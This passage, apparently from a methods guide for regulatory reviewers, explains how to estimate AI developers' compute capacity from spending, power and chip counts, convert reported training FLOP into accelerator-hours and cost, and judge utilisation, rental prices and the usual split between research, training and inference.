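| Implied price per H100e-hour | $2.07 | $1.38 | 67% |

The capacity estimates come from Epoch AI, and the hours assume that both companies' capacity grew steadily. Anthropic's hours start from an estimated 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. That estimate is based on press reports of Anthropic's spending, so it isn't an independent check on those reports.

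One of several explanations Epoch AI suggests for the mismatch is that Anthropic's chips do less work per watt. Anthropic uses a mixture of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt, against 977 for the others. Averaged over each fleet, though, the estimates differ little, at about 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and 890 for OpenAI, whose fleet includes older Nvidia chips. Raising Trainium2's share of the company's power from 20 to 80 percent lowers Anthropic's estimated capacity by only 15 percent, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

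Another possibility is that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, so that its year-end power was high relative to what it had paid since January. This can be tested with Anthropic's accounts, which became public when it prepared to sell shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives $2.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. The private research firm Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months, and the full-year figure is $7.33 billion. Anthropic therefore spent about $2.05 billion in the third quarter and $2.95 billion in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure is about two and a half times the quarterly average for the first half.

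Anthropic's fourth-quarter spending amounts to $11.8 billion a year. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its annual rate over the same three months was about $22 billion, which puts Anthropic at 54 percent of OpenAI. The full-year ratio on the prospectus figure is 45 percent. Anthropic's late growth therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between that ratio and the 74 percent that the power figures suggest. Nobody has published quarterly figures for OpenAI, and the effect would be smaller if its spending also grew late in the year.

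Cheaper chips could explain much of the remaining gap. At $7.33 billion, Anthropic's hours cost about $1.48 each, 28 percent less than OpenAI's and within the range of the August 2025 survey. SemiAnalysis estimates that a recent TPU costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. That is Google's cost rather than Anthropic's price, but it leaves Google room to charge less. Anthropic also built most of its fleet later than OpenAI did, when rental prices were lower.

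Correcting for one difference in accounting would make the mismatch worse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and Anthropic pays for the computing this takes, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute. Removing it would lower Anthropic's spending from 45 to about 40 percent of OpenAI's. Some other accounting difference, such as what each company counts as cloud computing, may still contribute to the mismatch.

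The power figure may also be wrong, because it is one company's estimate of a rival's capacity. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. At 1.0 GW, Anthropic would have had 53 percent of OpenAI's power, almost exactly its share of fourth-quarter spending, which would leave little discrepancy to explain.

Chip counts are evidence against a figure that low, but they don't rule it out. Amazon built a large campus in Indiana for Anthropic, called Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equal to 470,000 H100e, and drew over 600 MW. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too. Together, the two sites would give Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rents from Amazon and Google. For the total to reach 1.19 million, those other chips would have to supply roughly as much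 capacity as the two sites combined, and no outsider has counted them.

The power estimate gives Anthropic 4.9 billion hours, while dividing its $7.33 billion of spending by OpenAI's price of $2.07 an hour gives 3.5 billion. Late growth, cheaper chips and a possible overestimate in the memo could explain the difference, so a reviewer has no need to suspect anything odd in Anthropic's figures. But a reviewer who uses only one estimate should note that choosing the other would change the starting total by 1.4 billion hours.

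### How good was the press figure?

Anthropic's prospectus is a rare chance to check spending totals that come from unnamed sources. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about three times its 2024 total. The press figure for 2025 was $6.8 billion, which was 7 percent too low. That puts 2024 spending at about $2.4 billion, close to the press figure of $2.5 billion.

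Epoch AI allowed for an error of 20 percent in either direction, and the press figure was well within that range. Part of the gap may come from a difference in definition, because "compute and infrastructure" can include items that are not cloud chips. However, this comparison covers only one company in one year, and there is no prospectus to check OpenAI's $16.3 billion against. The same percentage error in OpenAI's figure would be about $1.3 billion, or 640 million H100e-hours at $2 each.

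Anthropic records its computing expense "as compute becomes available to us", Tom's Hardware reports, and the amount does not change with customer demand in the period. Its spending therefore tracks the computing hours available to it, whether or not it used them all.

A reviewer estimating Anthropic's capacity for 2026 can use only the part of its multi-year commitments that suppliers delivered and Anthropic paid for that year. Estimates of the total commitments differ because they cover different sets of contracts, some of them estimated or conditional. Reuters put Anthropic's planned spending on cloud, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range that starts at $542 billion, and Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got about $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic has kept revising its filing,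 with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dated November 17, so the reviewer should record which version a number came from.

### Prices after 2025

The spending estimate is getting harder to make. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Sacra's figures, more than in all of 2025. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $5 billion of that went on short-term compute, which Anthropic buys at higher prices when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

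Chip rental prices can vary widely. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to rent 110,000 chips. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times the long-contract price of a year earlier.

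Suppose Anthropic paid $4.50 per short-term hour and $1.50 per long-term hour. Its third-quarter spending would have bought 1.1 billion short-term hours and 3.2 billion long-term hours, or 4.3 billion in total. A reviewer who applied $1.50 to the whole bill would get 6.6 billion hours, and would have to account for about 2.2 billion hours that Anthropic never bought.

Companies that own their chips are also difficult to assess because they have no single bill to divide. SpaceX's share prospectus lists depreciation of its AI chips, which rose by $1.673 billion in 2025, on one line and combines cloud computing with infrastructure on others. Epoch AI uses those lines only to set an upper limit on the cloud capacity SpaceXAI might have rented, and counts the company's own chips directly. Anthropic may move in the same direction. Forlini reports that it has begun to lease data centres through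 partners under a programme called Anthropic Direct, and leased equipment can appear in accounts as depreciation and interest instead of a cloud bill.

### Counting chips at known sites

SpaceXAI's chips are the easiest to count of any large developer's because most are at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones, together equal to 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 held 110,000 GB200s, equal to 278,000 H100e, which brings the total to 554,000. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for rented and smaller sites and allows a one-in-three chance that some of a second batch at Colossus 2 was already running. Its median estimate is 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Relative to the median, this interval is much narrower than those for the other developers. The launch article for the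 same project gave a total of 615,000.

Adding up the capacity of known sites works well for a developer that keeps its chips at a few large sites, which satellite images and company statements can help identify. OpenAI spread its 2025 capacity over many more sites, so this method would give only a minimum.

### Whose chips count

The difference between owning chips and using them causes trouble in four places.

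**Models on partners' clouds.** Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 GW probably excludes these chips and puts them at up to about 25 percent of OpenAI's fleet, which would be 2 billion H100e-hours in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave an upper bound of 50 percent.

A reviewer can leave these chips out if OpenAI could not have switched them to training, but the inference estimate must then also leave out the customers they served. Counting the customers without the chips makes the residual too small by 2 billion hours, enough to hide a large amount of training. Nothing needs to be added for Anthropic, because its spending already covers such chips. The earlier article proposed adding roughly 25 percent to Anthropic's total for them, but adding that to the newer estimate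 would count the same chips twice.

**Labs inside larger companies.** Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, with perhaps 3.4 million running. Its finance chief said that about half of its AI computing served Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of Gemini, the model family made by its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimated the lab's share of each half and arrived at 46 percent of the running total, or 1.58 million H100e, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40 percent of Google's computing. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with the even split, since the lab's consumer products would add to that 40 percent.

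It is also unclear how Meta divides its AI chips between its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and choosing the posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that does not show how it divided the chips. Epoch AI assumes the lab's share is between 33 and 80 percent and calls this choice "vibe-sy". It estimates the lab's capacity at about 1 million H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

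The reviewer could avoid guessing the lab's share by counting the whole parent company's computing capacity, but would then have to estimate how much Google Search or Instagram uses. Counting the whole company has the advantage of including chips outside the lab, which another division might have used to train an unreported model.

**Capacity rented out.** In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The deal runs through 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A reviewer who assigns chips by owner counts Colossus 1 as SpaceXAI's for all of 2026, while one who works from Anthropic's spending counts the same chips as Anthropic's. If both estimates go into one comparison, the chips are counted twice.

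When a site changes hands during the year, its hours have to be split between the developers at the handover date. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e. If SpaceX handed over the whole site on May 1, SpaceXAI had about 0.8 billion H100e-hours there in the first four months of 2026, and Anthropic would have about 1.6 billion in the other eight. The hours for Google's rental from October have to be split the same way. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice once their initial periods are over, so the split could change quickly from 2027.

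Some of the chips a developer has bought may not be running yet. Chip makers record a sale on delivery, but the buyer still has to install the chips and connect them to power. CoreWeave, a cloud company, first said installation took about three months and later said it took weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips start running one quarter after delivery, about 16 million of them were running by then, and if the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million were. For Google, the same adjustment removes nearly a third of the chips it owned. A single average delay can also mislead, because some chips start running almost at once while others sit in storage for months.

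Rented capacity also arrives some time after the contract is signed. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only its two largest customers, which Epoch AI identifies as Microsoft and OpenAI, each contributed more than 10 percent. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year. A reviewer who counted the contract at its full annual rate would have estimated Meta's CoreWeave capacity at about three times the most it could have been using.

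## Converting reported FLOP into accelerator-hours and cost

Developers report training compute in FLOP, while the capacity estimates are in chip-hours. To compare the two, a reviewer has to work out how many hours a reported run took, and sometimes what those hours cost:

- hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = hours × price per hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's rated speed, utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieved, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

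An H100 has a rated speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 35 percent utilisation, it does about 1.25 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size above which SB 53 applies, therefore takes about 80 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15 percent utilisation, the same run takes 187 million chip-hours and costs $374 million.

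| Utilisation | H100-hours (million) | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 | $84 million | $112 million | $169 million |
| 35% | 80 | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 20% | 140 | $211 million | $281 million | $421 million |
| 15% | 187 | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated training costs at two Chinese developers for Epoch AI. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour and, for pre-training and fine-tuning, a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent. With those ranges, the 10^26 FLOP run would cost between $120 million and $562 million. Values outside the ranges are possible, because Denain and Wu set the ends at the 10th and 90th percentiles.

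Utilisation matters most for small developers. The run would have used 1.0 percent of OpenAI's estimated 7.9 billion H100e-hours in 2025 at 35 percent utilisation, and 2.4 percent at 15 percent. A developer with 100 million H100e-hours a year could have finished the run within the year at 35 percent utilisation, with little capacity left for anything else, but not at 15 percent.

The hourly price matters only when a reviewer estimates capacity from spending. At $2 an hour, OpenAI's $16.3 billion buys 8.2 billion hours, and an 80-million-hour run is 1.0 percent of them. At $3 an hour, the run is 1.5 percent. A reviewer who estimates capacity from power or chip counts can compare the hours directly.

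### What utilisation measures

Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens that the chips process each second by the FLOP needed per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak FLOP per second. They take the FLOP per token to be 6 × the number of parameters, as in the architecture-based method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the 6 as 2 × 3. The 2 is the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in when the model processes a token. The 3 includes the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

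This shortcut leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. In the 8-billion-parameter model that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses for its speed tests, attention makes up 22 percent of the operations. The developer Reflection leaves attention out of the utilisation figures in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where it would add only about 2 percent. Two teams whose chips ran equally fast could therefore report utilisation figures that differ by a fifth if only one counted attention.

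No training run reaches an accelerator's full rated speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites an estimate that an H100 can multiply matrices at no more than 794.5 trillion FLOP per second, or 80 percent of its rated speed. The models in that paper trained at an average of 558 trillion, or 56 percent of the rated speed.

Memory is one of the main limits. A chip must store intermediate results for the backward pass, and if they don't fit, it can discard some and recalculate them later. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that recalculating every block of a model cut peak memory use by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth. The EU rules don't require developers to count the repeated operations, and the usual formula leaves them out, so they take up accelerator-hours without adding to the reported FLOP.

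Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them per token. The FLOP count depends on the smaller number, although the chips must store and update all 501 billion parameters. In early tests by Tao and colleagues, training slowed as they added sub-networks, while the useful work per token barely changed.

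Chips that train one model together also have to exchange results, and some sit idle while the data crosses the network. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a 512-chip job at random across a cluster can make it two to three times slower.

Long runs lose more time to restarts. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips over 21.9 days, and the job had to recover 103 times. The median restart took about 10 minutes to resume training and another 50 to get back to 95 percent of full speed. Training steps that contributed to the final model took up 77 percent of the 21.9 days. The remaining time includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

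### Utilisation in published runs

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 38 to 43 percent utilization for pre-training on up to 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its model database, likewise gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs. Figures published since then vary more.

| Run | Chips | Utilisation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
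| Llama 3, 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | Training speed while running |
| Deep Ignorance models, 2025 | H100s | 56% | Average over all the training runs |
| Turkish legal models, 2026 | Up to 400 H100s | 19–21% | Median, without saving and testing |
| Olmo-core test, 2026 | 512 B300s | 38% | Speed of a 1.2-trillion-parameter model |
| Beam pre-training, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | Steady running |
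| Beam pre-training, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | Average including slow periods after restarts |
| Beam pre-training, 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | about 14% | The whole 21.9 days |

The figures for the Turkish models come from *Mecellem Models* (2026) and show that a small run on well-known chips can still have low utilisation. The Olmo-core figure is the 858 trillion FLOP per second that Tao and colleagues measured, divided by 2,250 trillion, the peak Reflection uses for its own chips. The measurement comes from a software test, so the figure is closer to a best case than to an average over weeks of training.

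The 14 percent for Beam is 18 percent utilisation multiplied by the 77 percent of time that counted. The introduction to *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the 21 percent as already including the effect of restarts, but the report's detailed table, which is the better guide, gives 18 percent after allowing for them.

The reviewer's figure has to be consistent with the other lines of the balance. If they convert the run at 18 percent, the time lost to restarts belongs under lost time. At 14 percent, the run already includes that time, and subtracting it again would make the residual too small.

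Denain and Wu's range of 15 to 35 percent fits these runs better than the older 30 to 50 percent, though they chose it because the Chinese companies used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. I would not read too much into Beam alone, since it is Reflection's first open-weight model and the last fifth of its run lost far less time than the rest. But large developers rarely publish such figures, and 35 percent is probably too high an assumption for a new mixture-of-experts model.

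### Reinforcement learning takes more hours per FLOP

In reinforcement learning, the model must generate attempts at each task before it can learn from them. It generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips read a large part of the model from memory but do little arithmetic with it. A chip's rated FLOP per second is therefore a poor guide to how fast it does this work. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference by their memory, the links between chips, and FLOP per second.

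Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or roughly 7.1 million chip-hours. This is more than twice the 3.2 million chip-hours used for its pre-training. For every chip updating the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others were generating text.

Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and don't explain the difference. The geometric means of these ranges are 10 percent and about 3 percent, so the choice changes the estimated accelerator-hours by a factor of about three. A reviewer who reuses the method should take the range from the code in Epoch AI's GitHub repository, because that code produced the published results.

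Beam's figures suggest that utilisation depends on which operations are counted. Only 16 to 20 percent of the chips in its reinforcement learning run were updating the model. Reflection doesn't give those chips' utilisation, but it measured 13.7 percent and 7.7 percent in the previous stage, when the model trained on long texts. If the updating chips had similar utilisation and the operations that generated text are excluded, utilisation across all the chips in the run was between 1 and 3 percent. That is within the appendix's range and below the main text's. Including the text generation operations would raise it.

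A reviewer should therefore convert each stage of training separately. The invented developer in the section on reported figures used 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release. At 25 percent utilisation, pre-training takes 90 million H100-hours. If the rest was all reinforcement learning at 5 percent, it takes another 84 million, nearly as much time for less than a fifth of the operations. Converting the whole 9.5 × 10^25 at 25 percent gives only 107 million hours, and the missing 67 million would end up in the residual and look like unreported computing.

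### 8-bit and 16-bit ratings

Chips calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. Epoch AI's H100e (H100-equivalent) is based on the H100's 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, while most published utilisation figures are percentages of the 16-bit rating, which is half as high.

The H100e's 8-bit definition causes no error while the reviewer works in hours. An H100 is one H100e at either 8 or 16 bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* lists a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for the GB200, which is 2.53 times an H100's and matches the multiple that Epoch AI uses at 8 bits. An error arises if the reviewer converts the reported FLOP to hours using the definition's 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The 10^26 run then seems to take 40 million hours instead of 80 million, and the residual is 40 million hours too large.

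The opposite mistake overstates the hours. If a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and reports using 25 percent of the 8-bit peak, a reviewer who calculates the hours from 25 percent of the 16-bit peak will get twice as many as the run took.

Engineers often measure utilisation against the 16-bit peak even when they train with lower-precision numbers. The Format-Aware Fusion paper does this for 4-bit training, so its utilisation describes effective speed and could in principle exceed 100 percent. Olmo-core's 38 percent is also a share of the 16-bit peak, although the run used 8-bit numbers. It would be 19 percent against an 8-bit peak twice as high. Either figure gives the right accelerator-hours if the reviewer multiplies it by the peak it was measured against.

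Peak-speed ratings can be inconsistent. Denain and Wu write that an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, but they use 1,513 trillion operations per second instead of 1,979 trillion for MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample trained with 8-bit numbers. The higher rating would cut their estimate of that model's accelerator-hours by about 24 percent.

### Price per chip-hour

The reviewer needs the average price the developer paid during the period, which may be far from the current market price. One-year H100 rental prices fell through 2024, reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and climbed back to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In May, Epoch AI estimated that chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

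Between January and late October 2026, rental prices rose 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites data from the price tracker Ornn. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and mainly adds memory, so it also counts as one H100e, even though its price rose much more. A single price per H100e-hour therefore fits a mixed fleet worse in 2026 than it did a year earlier.

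The type of rental affects the price as much as the date does. The table shows the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run's 80 million accelerator-hours at four prices.

| Price | Date | Per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $189 million |
| Ornn's H100 price at its peak | May 25, 2026 | $2.94 | $236 million |
| Bid from a buyer in Beijing | October 12, 2026 | about $2.12 | $170 million |
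| Amazon's prepaid blocks of chip time | October 2026 | $5.97 | $479 million |

The Ornn peak comes from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*, which reports that the price then fell by 3 to 9 percent. Amazon's price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026. The Beijing bid was 88,000 yuan a month for one server, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. The conversion assumes eight chips to a server, as the report's other prices imply, and 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2025 average that Denain and Wu use. The bid is only an offer, but it suggests that Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3.00 remains reasonable for Chinese developers.

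Spot and on-demand rentals are mostly the capacity cloud companies have left after filling their contracts, so a small change in demand can change the price a lot. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the B200's marketplace price rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. Posted on-demand prices are also misleading because, as SemiAnalysis explains, providers rarely change them, so a posted price can stay the same after every chip has been rented.

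Large developers rent most of their chips on four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 50 megawatts or more. Cloud companies can charge less per hour for these contracts because one customer fills the whole cluster and lenders offer better terms when income is guaranteed. In SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey, long contracts cost less per hour than one-year rentals did at their low in October.

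A contract also fixes the price at signing. Developers that signed long contracts in 2025 still pay about $1.50 in 2026, well below the spot price, while those that signed in 2023 may have paid more than the spot price for most of 2025. For a developer that uses both spot and contract compute, as Anthropic did in 2026, the reviewer needs a separate price estimate for each. An index that blends spot and contract prices, such as the one in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, tracks the whole market and won't match the bill of a company with a different mix.

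### Testing a reported figure against reported hours

Some developers publish both the FLOP and the chip-hours of a run, or enough detail to calculate them. The reviewer can then turn the formula around:

**utilisation = FLOP ÷ (hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second)**

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million H100-hours, which works out to 35 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput. That is slightly below the 38 to 43 percent Meta measured while the chips were running, as one would expect if the total hours include time lost to restarts.

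Beam is a harder test because Reflection doesn't state a FLOP total. It trained 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6,144 chips provided 3.2 million chip-hours over 21.9 days. At 2,250 trillion FLOP per second per chip, utilisation was about 13 percent, close to the 14 percent from Reflection's own measurements. A reviewer who had only the FLOP total and assumed 35 percent utilisation would have estimated 1.2 million chip-hours, little more than a third of the actual figure.

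Based on the estimate in *Deep Ignorance*, an implied utilisation above 80 percent on H100s at 16-bit precision should be impossible, and anything above 60 percent would need explaining. Possible explanations are that the reported accelerator-hours cover only part of the run or that the developer trained with 8-bit numbers.

Low implied utilisation is more relevant to unreported compute than high utilisation, but harder to interpret. Suppose a developer reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 30 million H100-hours. The implied utilisation is 8 percent. If the chips achieved 20 percent, the run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer should have notified the Commission. But 8 percent could also be accurate if much of the run was reinforcement learning, or if the hours include failed attempts. The developer's job logs would show which explanation is correct.

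The EU's documentation form asks for both FLOP and chip-days, so the AI Office could run this test on any company that fills it in. However, the errors the form permits would make the result imprecise. If the reported FLOP is off by up to 30 percent and the reported 2 × 10^5 chip-days is rounded to one significant figure, a true utilisation of 30 percent could appear as anything from 17 to 54 percent.

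When outsiders know more about a run's accelerator-hours than its FLOP, they can estimate its cost without assuming a utilisation rate. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, it estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That gives 86 million to 396 million H100-hours, which Epoch multiplied by $1.50 to $3 per hour. The range of hours is wider than the FLOP conversion gives for a run of known size, but it doesn't depend on any figure that OpenAI reported.

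## What share normally goes to research, training and inference

Once capacity and the reported runs are both in accelerator-hours, the reviewer still needs estimates for experiments and inference, the two largest entries in the balance. Large developers don't publish hours for either. A few have disclosed what they spent on computing for research and development (R&D) and for serving customers, usually to attract investors or because the law requires it before a share sale. The reviewer can divide these amounts by the total computing bill and multiply the resulting shares by the capacity estimate.

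Shares of spending match shares of chip-hours only if a chip-hour costs the same for research as for inference. This is roughly true for a company that rents most of its chips on similar contracts. The R&D share covers both final training runs and experiments, so the reviewer also needs to know how R&D compute is split between them.

### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, or 74 and 26 percent of the total. Final training runs took roughly a tenth of the R&D compute.

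OpenAI had given the underlying figures to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Journalists who saw the documents reported $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research compute over "multiple years", meaning it spread the cost across several years' accounts, so the $1 billion charged in 2024 would be only part of the bill. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which makes the bill $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

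The guess about amortisation makes little difference to the shares. A three-year schedule would raise R&D compute to $6 billion and its share from 74 to 77 percent. A much longer schedule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the main figures, which the Financial Times verified independently. OpenAI's total R&D costs in 2024, including staff, were $7.81 billion. On a four-year schedule, computing alone would account for $7 billion of that, leaving about $0.8 billion for everything else.

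The accounts also give an upper limit on inference's share of compute. Cost of revenue, which is what a company spends on delivering its product, was $2.65 billion in 2024. If all of it had paid for inference, inference would have taken 35 percent of compute instead of 26. Some of it probably paid for other things, such as customer support and payment fees.

The estimate of final training runs is weaker. Epoch AI gave each model a low and a high value, meant as the 10th and 90th percentiles:

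| Model | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 100,000 H100s for 165 days |
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3 and their variants) | 1% of the base model's compute | 30% of the base model's compute |
| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% of GPT-4o's base compute | 100% of GPT-4o's base compute |

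GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of all the final-run spending in the estimate. At the geometric means of its ranges, the run used about 63,000 chips for 122 days. That costs about $390 million at $2.12 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's price range. The "10 percent" for OpenAI is therefore mostly an estimate of one run, and OpenAI hasn't published the number of chips or days.

The 10 percent is uncertain because the number of chips, the duration and the price are each known only within a range. If they vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution, in which a value is as likely to be double the middle estimate as half of it, the cost of GPT-4.5 has a 90 percent interval of about $170 million to $900 million. With the cost of the other models fixed at the remaining $90 million, final runs would take between 5 and 20 percent of R&D compute.

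### Matching spending to releases

Developers pay for a model's training months before they release it. Epoch AI allowed for this by comparing OpenAI's 2024 spending with models released from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released it in February 2025, so the one-quarter shift was just enough to include it. If Epoch AI had counted only models released in 2024, final runs would have come to about 2 percent of R&D compute instead of 10 percent.

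When only a model's release date is public, offsetting the spending window by one quarter is a reasonable convention, but the result is sensitive to the offset because spending grows so fast. OpenAI's cloud bill rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, moving a twelve-month window by one quarter changes total spending by about 25 percent, even if the comparison includes the same models.

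If a developer does one very large run a year, the reviewer should calculate the share both with and without the largest run near each end of the period. If the results are as far apart as 2 and 10 percent, one year is not enough to establish the normal share, and an average over two or three years is safer.

### What the other 90 percent contains

Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models account for the rest of OpenAI's R&D compute. Epoch AI calculated this amount by estimating the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI had released or announced, then subtracting it from the R&D compute bill.

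This makes the 10 percent poor evidence that a developer has reported everything. If OpenAI had secretly trained a large model in 2024, its cost would be included in the other 90 percent. A reviewer who treated 90 percent as the normal share for research would then leave room for a secret model of the same relative size at every other developer.

Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because engineers wait between jobs, find bugs and restart failed work. If final runs take 10 percent of the hours but achieve three times the utilisation of other research, they account for 25 percent of the operations. Because the balance is in hours, the reviewer should apply the 10 percent directly and convert only the reported runs from FLOP to hours.

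### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese developers gave outsiders better data on total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the R&D compute reported in the listing documents with estimates of the developers' final training runs, again shifting the releases by one quarter.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
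| Models released | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as a share of R&D compute | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final-run cost implied by the share | $32 million | $27 million |

The developers disclosed the spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They drew 50,000 random combinations of price, utilisation and, where a model's training compute was unknown, FLOP. In each draw they applied the same price and utilisation rate to all the models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in price and utilisation therefore don't cancel out across a company's models, which makes the intervals wider.

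MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. Its final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Denain and Wu describe the median as about 40 percent of the company's training compute for the year, but it is more than half of the $32 million that the 22.6 percent share implies. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent.

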